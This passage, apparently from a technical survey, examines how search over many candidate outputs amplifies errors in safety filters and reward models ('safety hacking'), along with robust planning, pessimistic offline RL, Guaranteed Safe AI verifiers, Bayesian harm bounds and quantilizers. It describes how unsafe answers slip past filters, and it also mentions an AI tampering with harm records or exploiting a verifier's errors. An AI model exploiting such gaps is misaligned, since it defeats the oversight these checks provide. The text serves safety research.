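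For example, suppose 1% of samples are unsafe answers that pass the filter and score above 8, and 0.1% are safe answers that do the same. With N = 100, the chance of safety hacking is at least 57%. If instead 10% of samples are safe answers that pass the filter and score above 8, and only 0.01% are unsafe answers that do, the chance is at most about 1%.

As N grows, the winning score rises, so the outcome increasingly depends on which kind of answer is more common at very high scores. If the ratio of unsafe to safe answers grows without limit as the score rises, the probability of safety hacking approaches 1. This can happen even when reward errors are normally distributed, as long as their standard deviation is larger for unsafe answers.

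Wachi and colleagues demonstrate this in a toy problem. Of all samples, the filter correctly rejects 60%, correctly admits 39% that are safe, and wrongly admits 1% that are unsafe. The safe answers have a true reward of 0.8 and reward errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. The unsafe ones have a true reward of 0.2 and errors with a standard deviation of 1. When the system gave an answer, it was unsafe 2.3% of the time with N = 1 and 99.96% of the time with N = 8,192. When the standard deviations were equal, the rate instead fell to zero by N = 32.

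### Why low average error doesn't prevent it

Suppose a language model gives a safe answer 99.9% of the time and an equally useful but unsafe one 0.1% of the time. The filter correctly gives the safe answer a score of 1 but gives the unsafe one 0.95, just enough to pass. The reward model overrates the unsafe answer by 0.1 and is otherwise exact. The root-mean-square error is 0.03 for the filter and 0.003 for the reward model. Both would look excellent in a test. With N = 3,000 samples, the system still returns the unsafe answer 95% of the time.

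Wachi and colleagues prove that such cases exist however rare the unsafe answer is. The N needed for a given chance of failure grows in inverse proportion to the unsafe answer's probability. In such cases, making unsafe answers that pass the filter ten times rarer therefore allows a search only about ten times as large for the same chance of failure. The size of the reward error hardly matters, because any overrating that ranks the unsafe answer first is enough to cause a failure.

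### A bound that doesn't depend on N

Selection can do only limited harm if it stays close to the *filtered base distribution*, which is the base distribution with all rejected answers removed. Let κ be the share of unsafe answers in it, and let C be the average coverage ratio of the system's final answers relative to it. For any selection method, the chance of returning an unsafe answer differs from κ by at most

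√((C−1)·κ(1−κ))

The proof takes a few lines. Selection multiplies the probability of each admitted answer by some ratio. Under the filtered base distribution, these ratios average 1 and have variance C−1. The change in the unsafe share is the covariance between an answer's ratio and whether it is unsafe, and a covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations. The highest possible chance of an unsafe answer is then:

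| Unsafe share of admitted answers | C = 1 | C = 2 | C = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10.9% | 20.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 3.3% | 6.4% |

If a method keeps C fixed, its bound stays the same however many answers it draws. With best-of-N, C grows with the number of admitted answers. If it chooses among M admitted answers with no tied scores, C is M²/(2M−1), or roughly M/2. With an unsafe share of 1%, the bound reaches 100% at about 200 admitted answers.

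Wachi and colleagues keep C fixed by applying chi-squared pessimism to the admitted answers. In the toy problem, a strong penalty held the unsafe rate between 1.5% and 2.4% at every N. With a penalty one fiftieth as strong, the rate was 15% at N = 8,192.

The bound limits how much selection amplifies the filter's mistakes, but even with C = 1, the system returns a random admitted answer, which is unsafe with probability κ. A method that uses only reward scores can't distinguish safe admitted answers from unsafe ones, so reliably reducing this probability below κ requires a better filter or a reward model that happens to rank safe answers higher.

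### Tests on language models

Wachi and colleagues took 714 prompts from three public collections meant to elicit harmful answers, and sampled 256 answers to each from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their main filter was Llama Guard 3 with a threshold of 0.95, and their main reward model was Beaver. They used a separate classifier from HarmBench, a benchmark for harmful behavior, to label answers as unsafe. They also tested Skywork as the reward model and ShieldGemma as the filter, with ShieldGemma's threshold set to admit about as many answers as Llama Guard.

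The table gives the rate of safety hacking among cases where the system answered. The last two columns split the rate at N = 256 into cases where the filter admitted no safe answer and cases where an unsafe answer outscored the safe ones:

| Filter and reward model | N = 1 | N = 256 | No safe answer admitted | Unsafe answer outscored safe ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
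| Llama Guard 3, Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |
| ShieldGemma, Beaver | 12.1% | 14.8% | 1.0% | 13.8% |

Beaver and Skywork scored the same answers, all of which had passed the safety filter. Sampling more answers made the system less safe with Beaver and safer with Skywork. Among the highest-scoring answers, unsafe ones were relatively more common under Beaver and safe ones under Skywork. These trends could reverse at a much larger N, since 256 samples provide little evidence about extremely high scores.

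These increases are far smaller than in the toy problem. With Llama Guard and Beaver, 9.1% of admitted answers were unsafe before any reward selection, so most of the 13.4% comes from unsafe answers that the filter let through. Chi-squared pessimism kept the unsafe rate closer to that of a random admitted answer, which helped with Beaver. With Skywork, it returned unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, more often than best-of-N.

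A larger search also makes it more likely that at least one answer passes the filter. With ShieldGemma, the share of cases in which the system gave no answer fell from 14.2% to 1.3%. The share of all prompts that received an unsafe answer therefore probably rose by more than the table suggests. But the HarmBench classifier makes mistakes too, so some of the counted failures may be answers that the filter classified correctly.

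### The threshold as a safety margin

Raising the filter's threshold is the counterpart of constraint tightening, and it would work just as well if the filter's error were bounded in the same way. Suppose the filter's score is never off by more than 0.3 for any answer. An unsafe answer should score 0, so it scores at most 0.3, and a threshold of 0.5 removes every unsafe answer, no matter how many answers the search considers.

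Engineers usually know only a learned filter's average error. Wachi and colleagues show that if a filter has root-mean-square error ε and passes a share q of all answers, the unsafe share of the passing answers is at most ε²/(b²q), where b is the passing score. Raising b from 0.80 to 0.95 lowers this limit by at most 29%, and by less if fewer answers pass. The same change quadruples their limit on the reward lost by rejecting safe answers, which is proportional to 1/(1−b).

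These are worst-case limits, and a stricter threshold can do much better. In the toy problem, safe answers get a safety score of 0.95 and the unsafe ones that pass the filter get 0.90, so raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.92 would remove every unsafe answer and keep all the safe ones. But if the unsafe answers had scored 0.97, any threshold that removed them would have removed all the safe ones too. Wachi and colleagues used only one threshold for Llama Guard, so we can't tell from their experiments which case is more typical.

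Real filters make confident mistakes. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) compared filters on text from outside their training data. Qwen3Guard was the best on average at ranking unsafe text above safe text, but it made substantially more errors with over 90% confidence than their own filter did. A threshold of 0.9 would not catch unsafe text that a filter passes with such confidence. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examines a filter that reasons in writing before giving a verdict. Its scores were at 0 or 1 in 99.8% of cases, which leaves almost no room to adjust a threshold.

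Robots have the same problem when a simulator acts as the filter. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, added errors of about 10 cm to a simulator's predicted object positions. They kept only the actions predicted to cause no violation and chose the one with the best task score. On the same saved decisions, unsafe choices rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. Part of the rise may come from 268 decisions that the 5-candidate count excludes because no candidate passed. The simulator predicted zero violations for all of these unsafe choices, so a stricter threshold on its predictions could not have removed them.

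The full benchmark combined safety and task scores instead of filtering, and more search still helped slightly. The share of episodes with violations fell from 10.3% with one candidate to 9.1% with 75, averaged over three kinds of simulator error. With an accurate simulator it fell to 4.5%, so the errors removed most of the safety benefit.

Designers can also replace the threshold with a penalty. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) subtract a multiple of each answer's predicted harm from its reward. They use a small sample of prompts to set the multiple so that average predicted harm stays within a limit. An answer with high predicted harm can still be chosen if its reward is high enough, and the limit covers only harm that the learned model predicts.

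### How accurate a filter must be under search

A filter's error rate on single answers is a typical-plan bound, so it can badly understate the risk when a system makes many attempts. In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) prove an all-plan bound for filters. The probability of executing an unsafe action stays below a given level for every possible planner only if the probability that the filter admits at least one unsafe action is below that level, because some planner will choose any unsafe action the filter admits.

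Best-of-N requires less of the filter because only the N sampled answers matter, so it is enough to divide the permitted failure rate by N, as with error bounds. With N = 256, keeping the chance of an admitted unsafe answer in the pool below 1% means that at most about one sample in 26,000 can be an unsafe answer that the filter admits. Confirming this with 95% confidence would take about 77,000 representative, correctly labelled samples with no admitted unsafe answers among them.

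Engineers could raise the threshold as N grows. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) does this for a reward model that also judges whether an answer is acceptable. Rho and Lee collect scores on prompts for which the language model rarely gives an acceptable answer. If 95% of those scores fall below the normal threshold, the threshold for N = 32 is the score that 99.84% fall below, because 0.9984^32 is about 0.95. In a small test on 1,000 movie-review prompts, plain best-of-N wrongly accepted 104 answers with N = 1 and 210 with N = 32. Drawing up to two batches of 16 with the stricter thresholds reduced the number to 63, with little loss of average quality. The method still depends on the reward model's scores, so it can't remove an unacceptable answer that scores near the top of the range.

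Another option is to calibrate the filter on answers the search has selected. *Certified by Abstention* (Balaji, 2026) tested this with models that predict whether a solution to a math problem is correct. A threshold set on ordinary solutions was meant to keep the error rate among accepted solutions below a target. When the system submitted the highest-scoring of 32 solutions, the error rate rose to 1.12–1.52 times the target in three of four cases. Calibrating on selected solutions restored the guarantee, but in three of the four cases the system then accepted an average of at most 0.5% of solutions. The calibration sets had only 74 and 122 problems, so more data would probably allow the system to accept more.

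### Tree and beam search

Wachi and colleagues assume that the system draws all N answers independently from the same distribution. Their results also apply to complete robot plans drawn this way, but not to tree search or beam search, which repeatedly extends the highest-scoring partial answers. These methods use scores to decide what to generate next, so an unsafe answer that is very rare in the base distribution could become common in the pool. Wachi and colleagues expect that this could amplify the filter's mistakes more than independent sampling does, but they haven't measured it. As with the cross-entropy method, correcting the error rate for N no longer works. The condition Wan and colleagues prove still applies because it covers every action the filter would admit, however the search finds it.

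## Planning for the worst case over a set of models or rewards

Tube MPC keeps a system within its limits under every disturbance in an uncertainty set. A planner can apply the same idea to its whole objective by scoring each plan by its value under the worst model that fits the data, then picking the plan with the best score. Operations researchers have studied this approach since the 1970s for problems with uncertain probabilities. Later work extends it to neural network models and uncertain rewards, and uses it in proposals for controlling advanced AI.

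### Choosing by the worst case

Suppose a risky action gives a reward of 1 with an estimated probability of 0.9 and otherwise gives 0, while a safe action always gives 0.8. A planner that maximizes expected reward under the estimate takes the risky action. If the estimate could be off by 0.15, the true probability might be only 0.75, so a worst-case planner takes the safe action. The safe action's expected reward is 0.1 lower than the risky action's if the estimate is right, and 0.05 higher if the true probability is 0.75.

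Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, apply this reasoning to decisions over many steps. A *Markov decision process* consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of each next state. In a *robust* Markov decision process, the planner knows only that these probabilities lie in an uncertainty set. It looks for the policy that achieves

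max over policies of (min over models in the set of expected total reward)

Iyengar describes this as a game in which the planner commits to a policy and an adversary who has seen it picks the probabilities that give it the lowest value. The adversary is only a way to compute that value, so the method doesn't assume a real opponent.

If the set contains the true probabilities, every policy's expected reward is at least its worst-case score. Optimism is then never positive, so the optimizer's curse can't make the chosen policy look better than it is. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem, 2013) builds the set from a record of past behavior so that it contains the true parameters with a chosen probability. The planner's policy then achieves at least its worst-case value with at least that probability. This all-plan bound doesn't weaken as the search improves, because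 it covers every plan the search could find.

### The robust Bellman equation

Comparing every policy under every model would take far too long. Both papers instead work backwards from the end of the problem, as planners do when the probabilities are known. Let V(s) be the best worst-case value from state s. It satisfies

V(s) = max over a of min over p in P(s,a) of Σ p(s′) × [r(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)]

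Here P(s,a) is the set of possible probability distributions over the next state s′ after action a in state s, r is the reward and γ is the discount factor. For each action, the planner finds the distribution that gives the lowest expected value, then takes the action whose lowest value is highest. If γ is below 1, repeating this calculation from any starting guess converges to the right values.

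Worst-case planning becomes more pessimistic as the number of risky steps grows. If a plan needs five risky actions in a row to succeed, and each has an estimated 90% chance of success, the plan's estimated chance of success is 59%. If each action's chance could be as low as 75%, the plan's worst-case chance is 24%.

The inner minimization adds little work if the set has a convenient shape. For the sets that Nilim and El Ghaoui recommend, it reduces to a search over a single number, and they conclude that robustness comes "at practically no extra computing cost". The calculation still has to visit every state, which is impossible for a robot that plans from camera images.

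### How the data and the shape of the set affect the choice

An *interval set* gives each next state's probability its own lower and upper limit. An *L1 set* limits the total absolute change in the probabilities, so the worst case moves half that total from the best next states to the worst one. A *KL set* limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the estimated probabilities, and its worst case multiplies each next state's estimated probability by a factor that is larger for worse states.

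Iyengar derives the size of a KL set from the amount of data. With many observations, twice their number times the divergence between the true and estimated probabilities follows a standard chi-squared distribution. For two outcomes and a confidence level of 95%, the limit on the divergence is 1.92/n, where n is the number of observations. He also gives an L1 set that is certain to contain the KL set. Applied to the risky action, with the estimate staying at 0.9, the two sets give these worst cases:

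| Observations | Lowest probability, KL set | Lowest probability, L1 set |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.747 | 0.681 |
| 50 | 0.808 | 0.761 |
| 100 | 0.836 | 0.802 |
| 1,000 | 0.881 | 0.869 |

The planner takes the risky action once the lowest probability in the set exceeds 0.8. This requires 44 observations with the KL set and 97 with the L1 set, so between those counts the decision depends on which set the engineer chose.

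Interval sets can make plans even more cautious. Suppose an action can fail in ten ways, each with an estimated probability of 1% and an interval from 0 to 2%. The worst case sets all ten to 2%, which doubles the total chance of failure from 10% to 20%. In real data, some of the ten estimates would probably be too low and others too high. Nilim and El Ghaoui argue that intervals represent statistical uncertainty poorly and can lead to very conservative policies.

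A KL set can also be too optimistic, because Iyengar's version gives zero probability to any outcome that never occurred in the data. If an action has succeeded 100 times out of 100, its worst-case chance of failure is zero. Nilim and El Ghaoui also describe a set defined by the divergence in the other direction. With the same limit of 0.0192, that set allows a failure rate of up to 1.9%, and the L1 set allows up to 9.8%. The choice of set matters a lot for planners, because a search for unusual plans is likely to run into outcomes missing from the data.

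Iyengar compared robust and ordinary policies on randomly generated problems in which the planner decides when to stop and collect a reward. At a confidence level of 95%, the robust policy earned about 15% less than the ordinary one if the estimated probabilities were exact. In the worst case, it earned more than 2.5 times as much. He computed both figures from the estimates and the uncertainty set, so they don't show which policy earns more under the true probabilities. He suggests that the two policies differ in only a few critical states.

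### Why independence makes planning easier and more cautious

The robust Bellman equation lets the adversary choose the worst probabilities separately in each state. This is valid if the uncertainty set is *rectangular*, meaning that any permitted probabilities in one state can occur with any permitted probabilities in the others. The name comes from the case of two numbers that each vary freely within an interval, where the possible pairs form a rectangle.

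With a rectangular set, the adversary's choice at the first step doesn't restrict its later choices. The planner can therefore compute the worst-case future value from each next state, then find the worst-case probabilities of reaching those states. Iyengar's proof of the equation depends on this separation.

Even for a fixed policy, finding the worst case can be extremely hard when the adversary's choices in different states are linked. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) proves this with an example in which a traveler moves between cities along one-way roads and earns a reward at each visit to the starting city. The adversary sets the probability of taking each road, but the probabilities on the roads into each city must add up to one. The reward is lowest when the route visits every other city exactly once before returning, and nobody knows a fast general method for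 deciding whether a map contains such a route.

Engineers therefore often use a rectangular set even when they know the uncertainties are linked. Suppose a drone flies to a site and back, 30 minutes each way in still air. A steady wind makes one leg 10 minutes longer and the other 10 minutes shorter, but its direction is unknown. The round trip takes 60 minutes in either case. A rectangular set allows a headwind on both legs, for a total of 80 minutes. With a 70-minute battery, the planner rejects the flight even though it is safe in either wind direction.

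Rectangular planning can also ignore what the planner could learn. In an example from Grand-Clément, one of two actions always leads to a reward and the other never does, but the planner doesn't know which is which. The planner chooses at every second step. With a discount factor of 0.9, these are the best guarantees:

| What the adversary can do | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|
| Fix the good action once | 4.29 |
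| Switch the good action before each choice | 2.37 |
| Make both actions bad | 0 |

If the good action stays the same, the planner can choose at random the first time, learn from the result, and choose correctly from then on. If the good action can switch, the best the planner can do is keep choosing at random. The last row is the most independent kind of set, in which the adversary chooses separately for each action in each state. The equation above uses this kind of set, so it doesn't include any benefit from learning. Grand-Clément credits Wiesemann and colleagues with proving that under general sets, the best policy may need to remember what has happened.

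The confidence level can make planning even more cautious. *Beyond Confidence Regions* argues that sets built from standard statistical inequalities are too conservative. It proposes Bayesian sets that give better policies with the same guarantee, even though they aren't confidence regions for the true probabilities.

### Sets of distributions

Worst-case planning ignores how likely each model in the set is. *Distributionally robust* planning uses partial knowledge of these probabilities. It considers a set of distributions over the models and chooses the plan with the best expected value under the worst distribution in the set.

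*Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* represents the uncertainty with nested sets, each with its own confidence level. For the risky action, suppose the success probability is at least 0.85 with 80% confidence and at least 0.75 with 99% confidence. The worst distribution consistent with these bounds puts 80% of its weight on 0.85, 19% on 0.75 and 1% on zero, for an expected reward of 0.82. The planner therefore chooses the risky action, whereas a planner that used only the 99% set would choose the safe one.

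In predictive control, the set often contains all distributions close to a sample of recorded disturbances. *Distributionally robust two-stage model predictive control* (Zheng, Huang and Zhu, 2026) measures closeness by the Wasserstein distance, which is based on how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. With the simplest form of this distance, a limit of 0.02 lets every recorded disturbance shift by 0.02, or a tenth of them shift by 0.2. Unlike Iyengar's KL set, this set includes distributions in which disturbances absent from the sample can occur.

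More data justify a smaller limit, because the sample resembles the true distribution more closely. Zheng and colleagues cite results showing that a suitable set contains the true distribution with high probability. In their problem, however, the mean and spread of the disturbances can change over time, so old samples may be of little use for predicting the next one. Their proofs assume that the true distribution is in the set. Their controller penalizes violations of the state limits rather than forbidding them, so it always finds a plan but doesn't guarantee that the state stays within those limits the way a tube does.

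### Pessimism with neural network models

A neural network dynamics model doesn't come with an uncertainty set, and nobody can solve the robust Bellman equation over all possible camera images. Two methods from 2020 replaced the set with a simpler form of pessimism. Both were designed to learn from a fixed collection of recorded behavior, without trying new actions.

*MOReL* (Kidambi et al., 2020) divides state-action pairs into known and unknown. A pair is known if the model's error there, measured by total variation, is guaranteed to be at most α. The planner uses the learned model for known pairs. Any unknown pair leads to an artificial state called HALT, which the planner can never leave and where it receives a large penalty at every step. A plan that passes through an unknown pair therefore can't collect any reward the model predicts beyond it.

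Suppose that rewards lie between −R and R, the penalty is R per step, and the distribution of starting states is known. Kidambi and colleagues prove that for any policy,

value in the pessimistic model ≤ true value + 2γRα/(1−γ)²

This resembles the simulation lemma, except that the model has to be accurate only in the known region. With γ = 0.9, R = 1 and α = 0.001, no policy's estimated value can exceed its true value by more than 0.18, on a scale from −10 to 10. However, the method can miss a very good policy if the data don't include the actions that policy needs. MOReL matched or set the best result on 12 of 20 combinations of task and dataset, compared with 5 for the best earlier method.

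The theorem requires a guarantee of accuracy, which neural networks don't provide. As *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, MOReL in practice trains several models and labels a state-action combination unknown if their predictions differ by more than a threshold. But models trained on the same data can make the same mistake, so MOReL can miss a combination where the predictions are wrong.

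MOPO, the other 2020 method, uses a gradual penalty. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives its reward as

penalized reward = r − λu

where u measures disagreement among the models and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For example, suppose an unfamiliar plan has a predicted reward of 10 with an uncertainty of 4, and a familiar one has a predicted reward of 7 with an uncertainty of 0.5. With λ = 1 the planner prefers the familiar plan, 6.5 to 6. With λ = 0.5 it prefers the unfamiliar one, 8 to 6.75. The penalty makes the score a safe underestimate only if λu is at least as large as the model's error for every plan the search might choose.

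Recent papers disagree about how far to trust these uncertainty estimates. *UNIQ* (2026) calls disagreement among models a reliable sign that a model is outside its training data, but notes that MOPO doesn't calibrate it against observed errors. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says ensembles tend to give better-calibrated estimates than the alternatives. It adds that far from the data, the predicted reward and uncertainty may both be wrong, and that λ needs careful tuning. According to *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026), MOPO often fails to match expert performance even when the data include expert behavior, which suggests the penalty can be too strong.

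*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) tested the penalty with a robot world model. Without it, the trained policy earned more reward in the model but visited more uncertain states. A larger λ reduced the gap between the reward in the model and the reward in a simulator, partly by lowering the reward in the model. The penalty therefore reduces optimism, but these results don't show that the penalized score is a lower bound. A planner that searches harder will favor plans on which the models are wrong but agree.

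MOReL's hard boundary is also still in use. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stops its predictions when they reach unfamiliar states and shows that this is equivalent to planning with a HALT state that gives zero reward. Zero is pessimistic only if continuing would usually bring more reward. In a task where every step has a negative reward, the planner might head for unfamiliar states to avoid further negative rewards.

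### Uncertainty about the reward

A planner with a perfect dynamics model can still pursue the wrong goal. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) treats the reward function a designer writes as evidence about what the designer wants. The written function is a proxy that the designer chose with certain situations in mind, and it may be wrong in others.

The method assumes that designers are likely to choose proxies that "lead to high true utility behavior in the training environment" (*Active Inverse Reward Design*, 2018). For each possible true reward function, the method calculates how much true reward a robot following the proxy would have earned in the training environment. The more it would have earned, the more probable that reward function becomes, because the designer would have been more likely to choose that proxy. If two reward functions differ only about something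 that never appeared in training, the choice of proxy doesn't change their relative probability.

In the lava experiment, a designer programs a robot to cross a grid to a target quickly while staying off the grass. The training grids contain no lava, so the proxy provides no useful information about it. The test grids do, and the robot should avoid it. Two versions of the experiment gave the robot a direct indicator for each kind of terrain, while in two harder versions it had to infer the terrain type from raw observations. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that the robot avoided lava in the harder versions too.

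A planner can be uncertain about the reward and still take a risky route. Suppose reaching the target is worth 10 and each step subtracts 1. A three-step route crosses two squares of lava, and a seven-step route goes around it. The proxy reward is consistent with lava being worth −5, 0 or 5 per square, with equal probability. The short route is then worth −3, 7 or 17, for an average of 7, and the long route is always worth 3. A planner that maximizes the average therefore crosses the lava, while one that maximizes the worst case goes around it.

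*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several ways to plan cautiously. The planner can take the worst case separately at each state or once for the whole route, or it can compare each state's reward with that of a reference point. Taking the worst case at each state is more cautious because different reward functions can supply the worst value at different points along the route, which is the same effect as rectangularity. A reference point helps because adding 100 to every reward in one function can change which function looks worst without changing which of two equally long routes is better under that function.

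A robot that plans this way avoids anything unfamiliar, so it would also avoid a new bridge that makes the trip faster and safer. The method also relies on the designer choosing a proxy reward that works well in training. If the designer overlooked a problem there, the robot may become confident in the wrong reward. The experiment used a small grid with four kinds of terrain, so it provides little evidence of how well the method would work for the goals people give language models.

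### Guaranteed Safe AI

Some alignment researchers want to use worst-case reasoning to check the actions of very capable AI systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes a family of such proposals, each with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. A safety specification states which consequences are acceptable. A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or at least gives an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

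The AI can remain a black box, because the verifier checks what it does. As with tube MPC, a stronger search can't produce an approved plan that violates the specification, provided the world model is right. A plan must also be able to satisfy the specification completely, so that the AI has no reason to optimize further.

The world model can allow for several outcomes instead of predicting just one. Because human behavior is hard to predict, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a set of possible behaviors for each person and requiring the plan to be safe under all of them. Choosing the size of this uncertainty set is difficult, as it usually is, because including everything a person might do would rule out most useful plans, while a narrower set might leave out what the person actually does.

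Dalrymple and colleagues rank approaches to building world models by how much safety each would provide. A simulator learned from data, whose workings nobody understands, ranks low. Models that human experts have fully checked rank higher, and models proven to be consistent with the laws of physics rank higher still. Engineers already build models by hand for controllers in aircraft and self-driving cars. For an AI that deals with people or the economy, Dalrymple and colleagues expect that other AI systems would have to help write the model.

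One objection is that the world is too complicated for any such model to be accurate enough. One of their three replies is that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proven safe in the model for n steps will be safe in the real world with probability at least (1−ε)ⁿ. Over a thousand steps, this bound is 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but only 37% if ε is one in a thousand. However, ε has to hold for the plans the AI chooses, and testing the model on ordinary plans only bounds its error on plans like those.

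They also argue that an AI can be seriously dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which means that accurate models of the world must be possible. This is reasonable, but the AI may need to predict only whether its plan will succeed, while the verifier has to predict every side effect that matters for safety, which could be much harder. The argument also doesn't show that people could check the AI's model.

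Their last reply is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because engineers can examine and test explicit assumptions. But stating an assumption is no evidence that it is true, and a formal proof could make people more confident in a system than its world model justifies.

### A limit on the probability of harm

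In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a verifier of this kind that learns its world models from data. It uses many theories of how the world works, each with a *posterior* probability based on how well it fits the data and how plausible it was beforehand. Before the AI acts, each theory predicts the probability that the action will cause harm. The verifier blocks the action if any theory that is still plausible predicts too high a probability of harm.

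To decide which theories are plausible enough, the verifier ranks them by posterior probability. It keeps a theory if that theory holds at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. For example, five theories might judge an action like this:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Share of running total | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
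| A | 60% | 100% | 0.1% |
| B | 25% | 29% | 1% |
| C | 10% | 11% | 2% |
| D | 4% | 4% | 50% |
| E | 1% | 1% | 90% |

With α = 5%, the verifier keeps A, B and C, and its upper bound on the chance of harm is 2%. With α = 3%, it also keeps D, and the bound rises to 50%. The average prediction, weighted by posterior probability, is 3.4%. A verifier that allows up to a 5% chance of harm would therefore approve the action if it used the average and block it if it used the bound with α = 3%.

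Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1−δ, the verifier never discards the true theory. In that case, the true chance of harm never exceeds the limit, at any time or for any action. This is another all-plan bound, so it holds however hard the AI searches for actions.

The guarantee may require a tiny α. If the prior spreads its probability evenly over 1,024 theories, a 95% guarantee needs α below about 0.00005. Many priors halve a theory's probability for each extra bit needed to describe it, so for a 100-bit theory, α would have to be below 10⁻³¹. A realistic theory of the world would need far more than 100 bits. With α this small, the verifier keeps theories that are almost certainly false, and any of them can block an action. More data makes false theories less probable, but only when their predictions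 about what the AI observes differ from the true theory's.

If the data are independent samples from a fixed distribution, a simpler rule works. The verifier uses the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm (theory D in the example). After enough data, the true chance of harm is no higher than this theory predicts. But the theorem doesn't give the amount of data needed, and an AI that changes the world as it acts doesn't produce independent samples.

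Bengio and colleagues tested both rules in a game with ten actions and 1,024 possible theories of how much reward each action gives. The game explodes if a reward exceeds a limit, so the actions with the highest rewards are the most dangerous. With α close to zero, the verifier rejected almost everything, which prevented most explosions but yielded little reward. It rarely rejected anything when α was close to 1, and explosions were common. At moderate values, it did about as well as a verifier that used the average prediction, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

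For large α, the limit was at or above the true chance of harm more often than the theorem requires, but mainly for less dangerous actions. When an action had a 50% chance of causing an explosion, the verifier usually underestimated that chance. A planner that seeks high rewards in this game tends to choose those actions, so a good average record would give false confidence in the verifier.

All of this requires the true theory to be on the list. If it is missing, and the data are independent samples, the posterior concentrates on the theories whose predictions are closest to the data. Those theories can predict ordinary events well and still be wrong about a rare disaster, so the limit on harm no longer holds. Bengio and colleagues suggest looking for limits that need only partial theories, which describe how one action could go wrong without explaining everything else. They list this as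 an open problem.

A list of several theories does help with one kind of deception. Suppose the AI could tamper with the system that records harm. Under one theory, harm is whatever really hurts people, and under another, it is whatever the system records. The two theories make the same predictions until the recording fails, so data from before then can't distinguish them. With a small enough α, the verifier keeps both. If tampering is harmful under the first theory, the verifier can block the AI's first attempt.

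Neither proposal is close to controlling a general-purpose AI. Bengio and colleagues call it an open question whether the program that Dalrymple and colleagues describe can be carried out. Their own method needs posterior probabilities that take too much computation to calculate exactly, a fast search for the most cautious plausible theory, and a way to define "harm" so that a theory can predict it. They expect to use neural networks for much of this. The estimated limit on harm would then contain errors, and they ask how to ensure that the AI proposing actions hasn't learned to exploit those errors.

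## Quantilizers and other proposals to optimize less

A worst-case guarantee holds only if one of the models the planner considers is correct, and nobody knows how to ensure this for a general-purpose AI. Some alignment researchers propose weakening the search instead and accepting that the models have unknown errors. A planner that stays close to ordinary behavior will rarely reach the plans on which its models are badly wrong.

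### How a quantilizer works

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced quantilizers in a 2016 paper. MIRI's summary of the paper, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an AI told to make money on the stock market. The objective doesn't mention market crashes, so a maximizer might cause one if that were profitable.

A *quantilizer* starts from a base distribution, such as the plans a person might try, weighted by how likely the person is to try them. It ranks the plans by predicted value, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks from that fraction at random, in proportion to base probability. With q = 1, it imitates the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it approaches a maximizer that considers only plans in the base distribution. Here is how it treats four plans:

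| Plan | Predicted value | Base probability | Probability with q = 0.5 | Probability with q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 5% | 10% | 50% |
| B | 7 | 15% | 30% | 50% |
| C | 4 | 30% | 60% | 0% |
| D | 2 | 50% | 0% | 0% |

With q = 0.1, plan A fills half of the top 10%, and part of plan B fills the rest. When several plans tie at the cutoff, the definition in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) divides the remaining probability among them in proportion to their base probabilities.

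Keeping a fraction q of the distribution and scaling it back up to 100% multiplies the probability of any plan by at most 1/q. Let P(a) be the base probability of plan a, Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer, and c(a) any cost that is never negative. Then

Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ Σ (P(a)/q)·c(a) = (1/q) × expected cost under the base distribution

Engineers need good reason to think that the harm is low on average under the base distribution, but they don't need to know what the harm is. For example, if people doing a task cause a serious accident once in a million attempts, a quantilizer that draws on their behavior with q = 0.1 causes one at most once in 100,000. This is true even if nobody has thought of that kind of accident and the learned models give it the highest score, because errors in the models affect only the ranking.

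Demski and Garrabrant compare quantilization to picking an apple from a heap that contains one rotten apple. If the heap has 10,000 apples, the top 1% has 100, so a picker who chooses at random from those 100 has at most a 1% chance of getting the rotten one, however badly they judge apples.

### Best-of-N has a similar bound

Best-of-N can return an answer only if it draws that answer. The probability of drawing it in N tries is at most N times its base probability, so best-of-N makes no answer more than N times as likely. Both Huang et al. and Sriraman and Block use this fact in their proofs. The quantilizer's cost bound therefore also holds for best-of-N, with N in place of 1/q.

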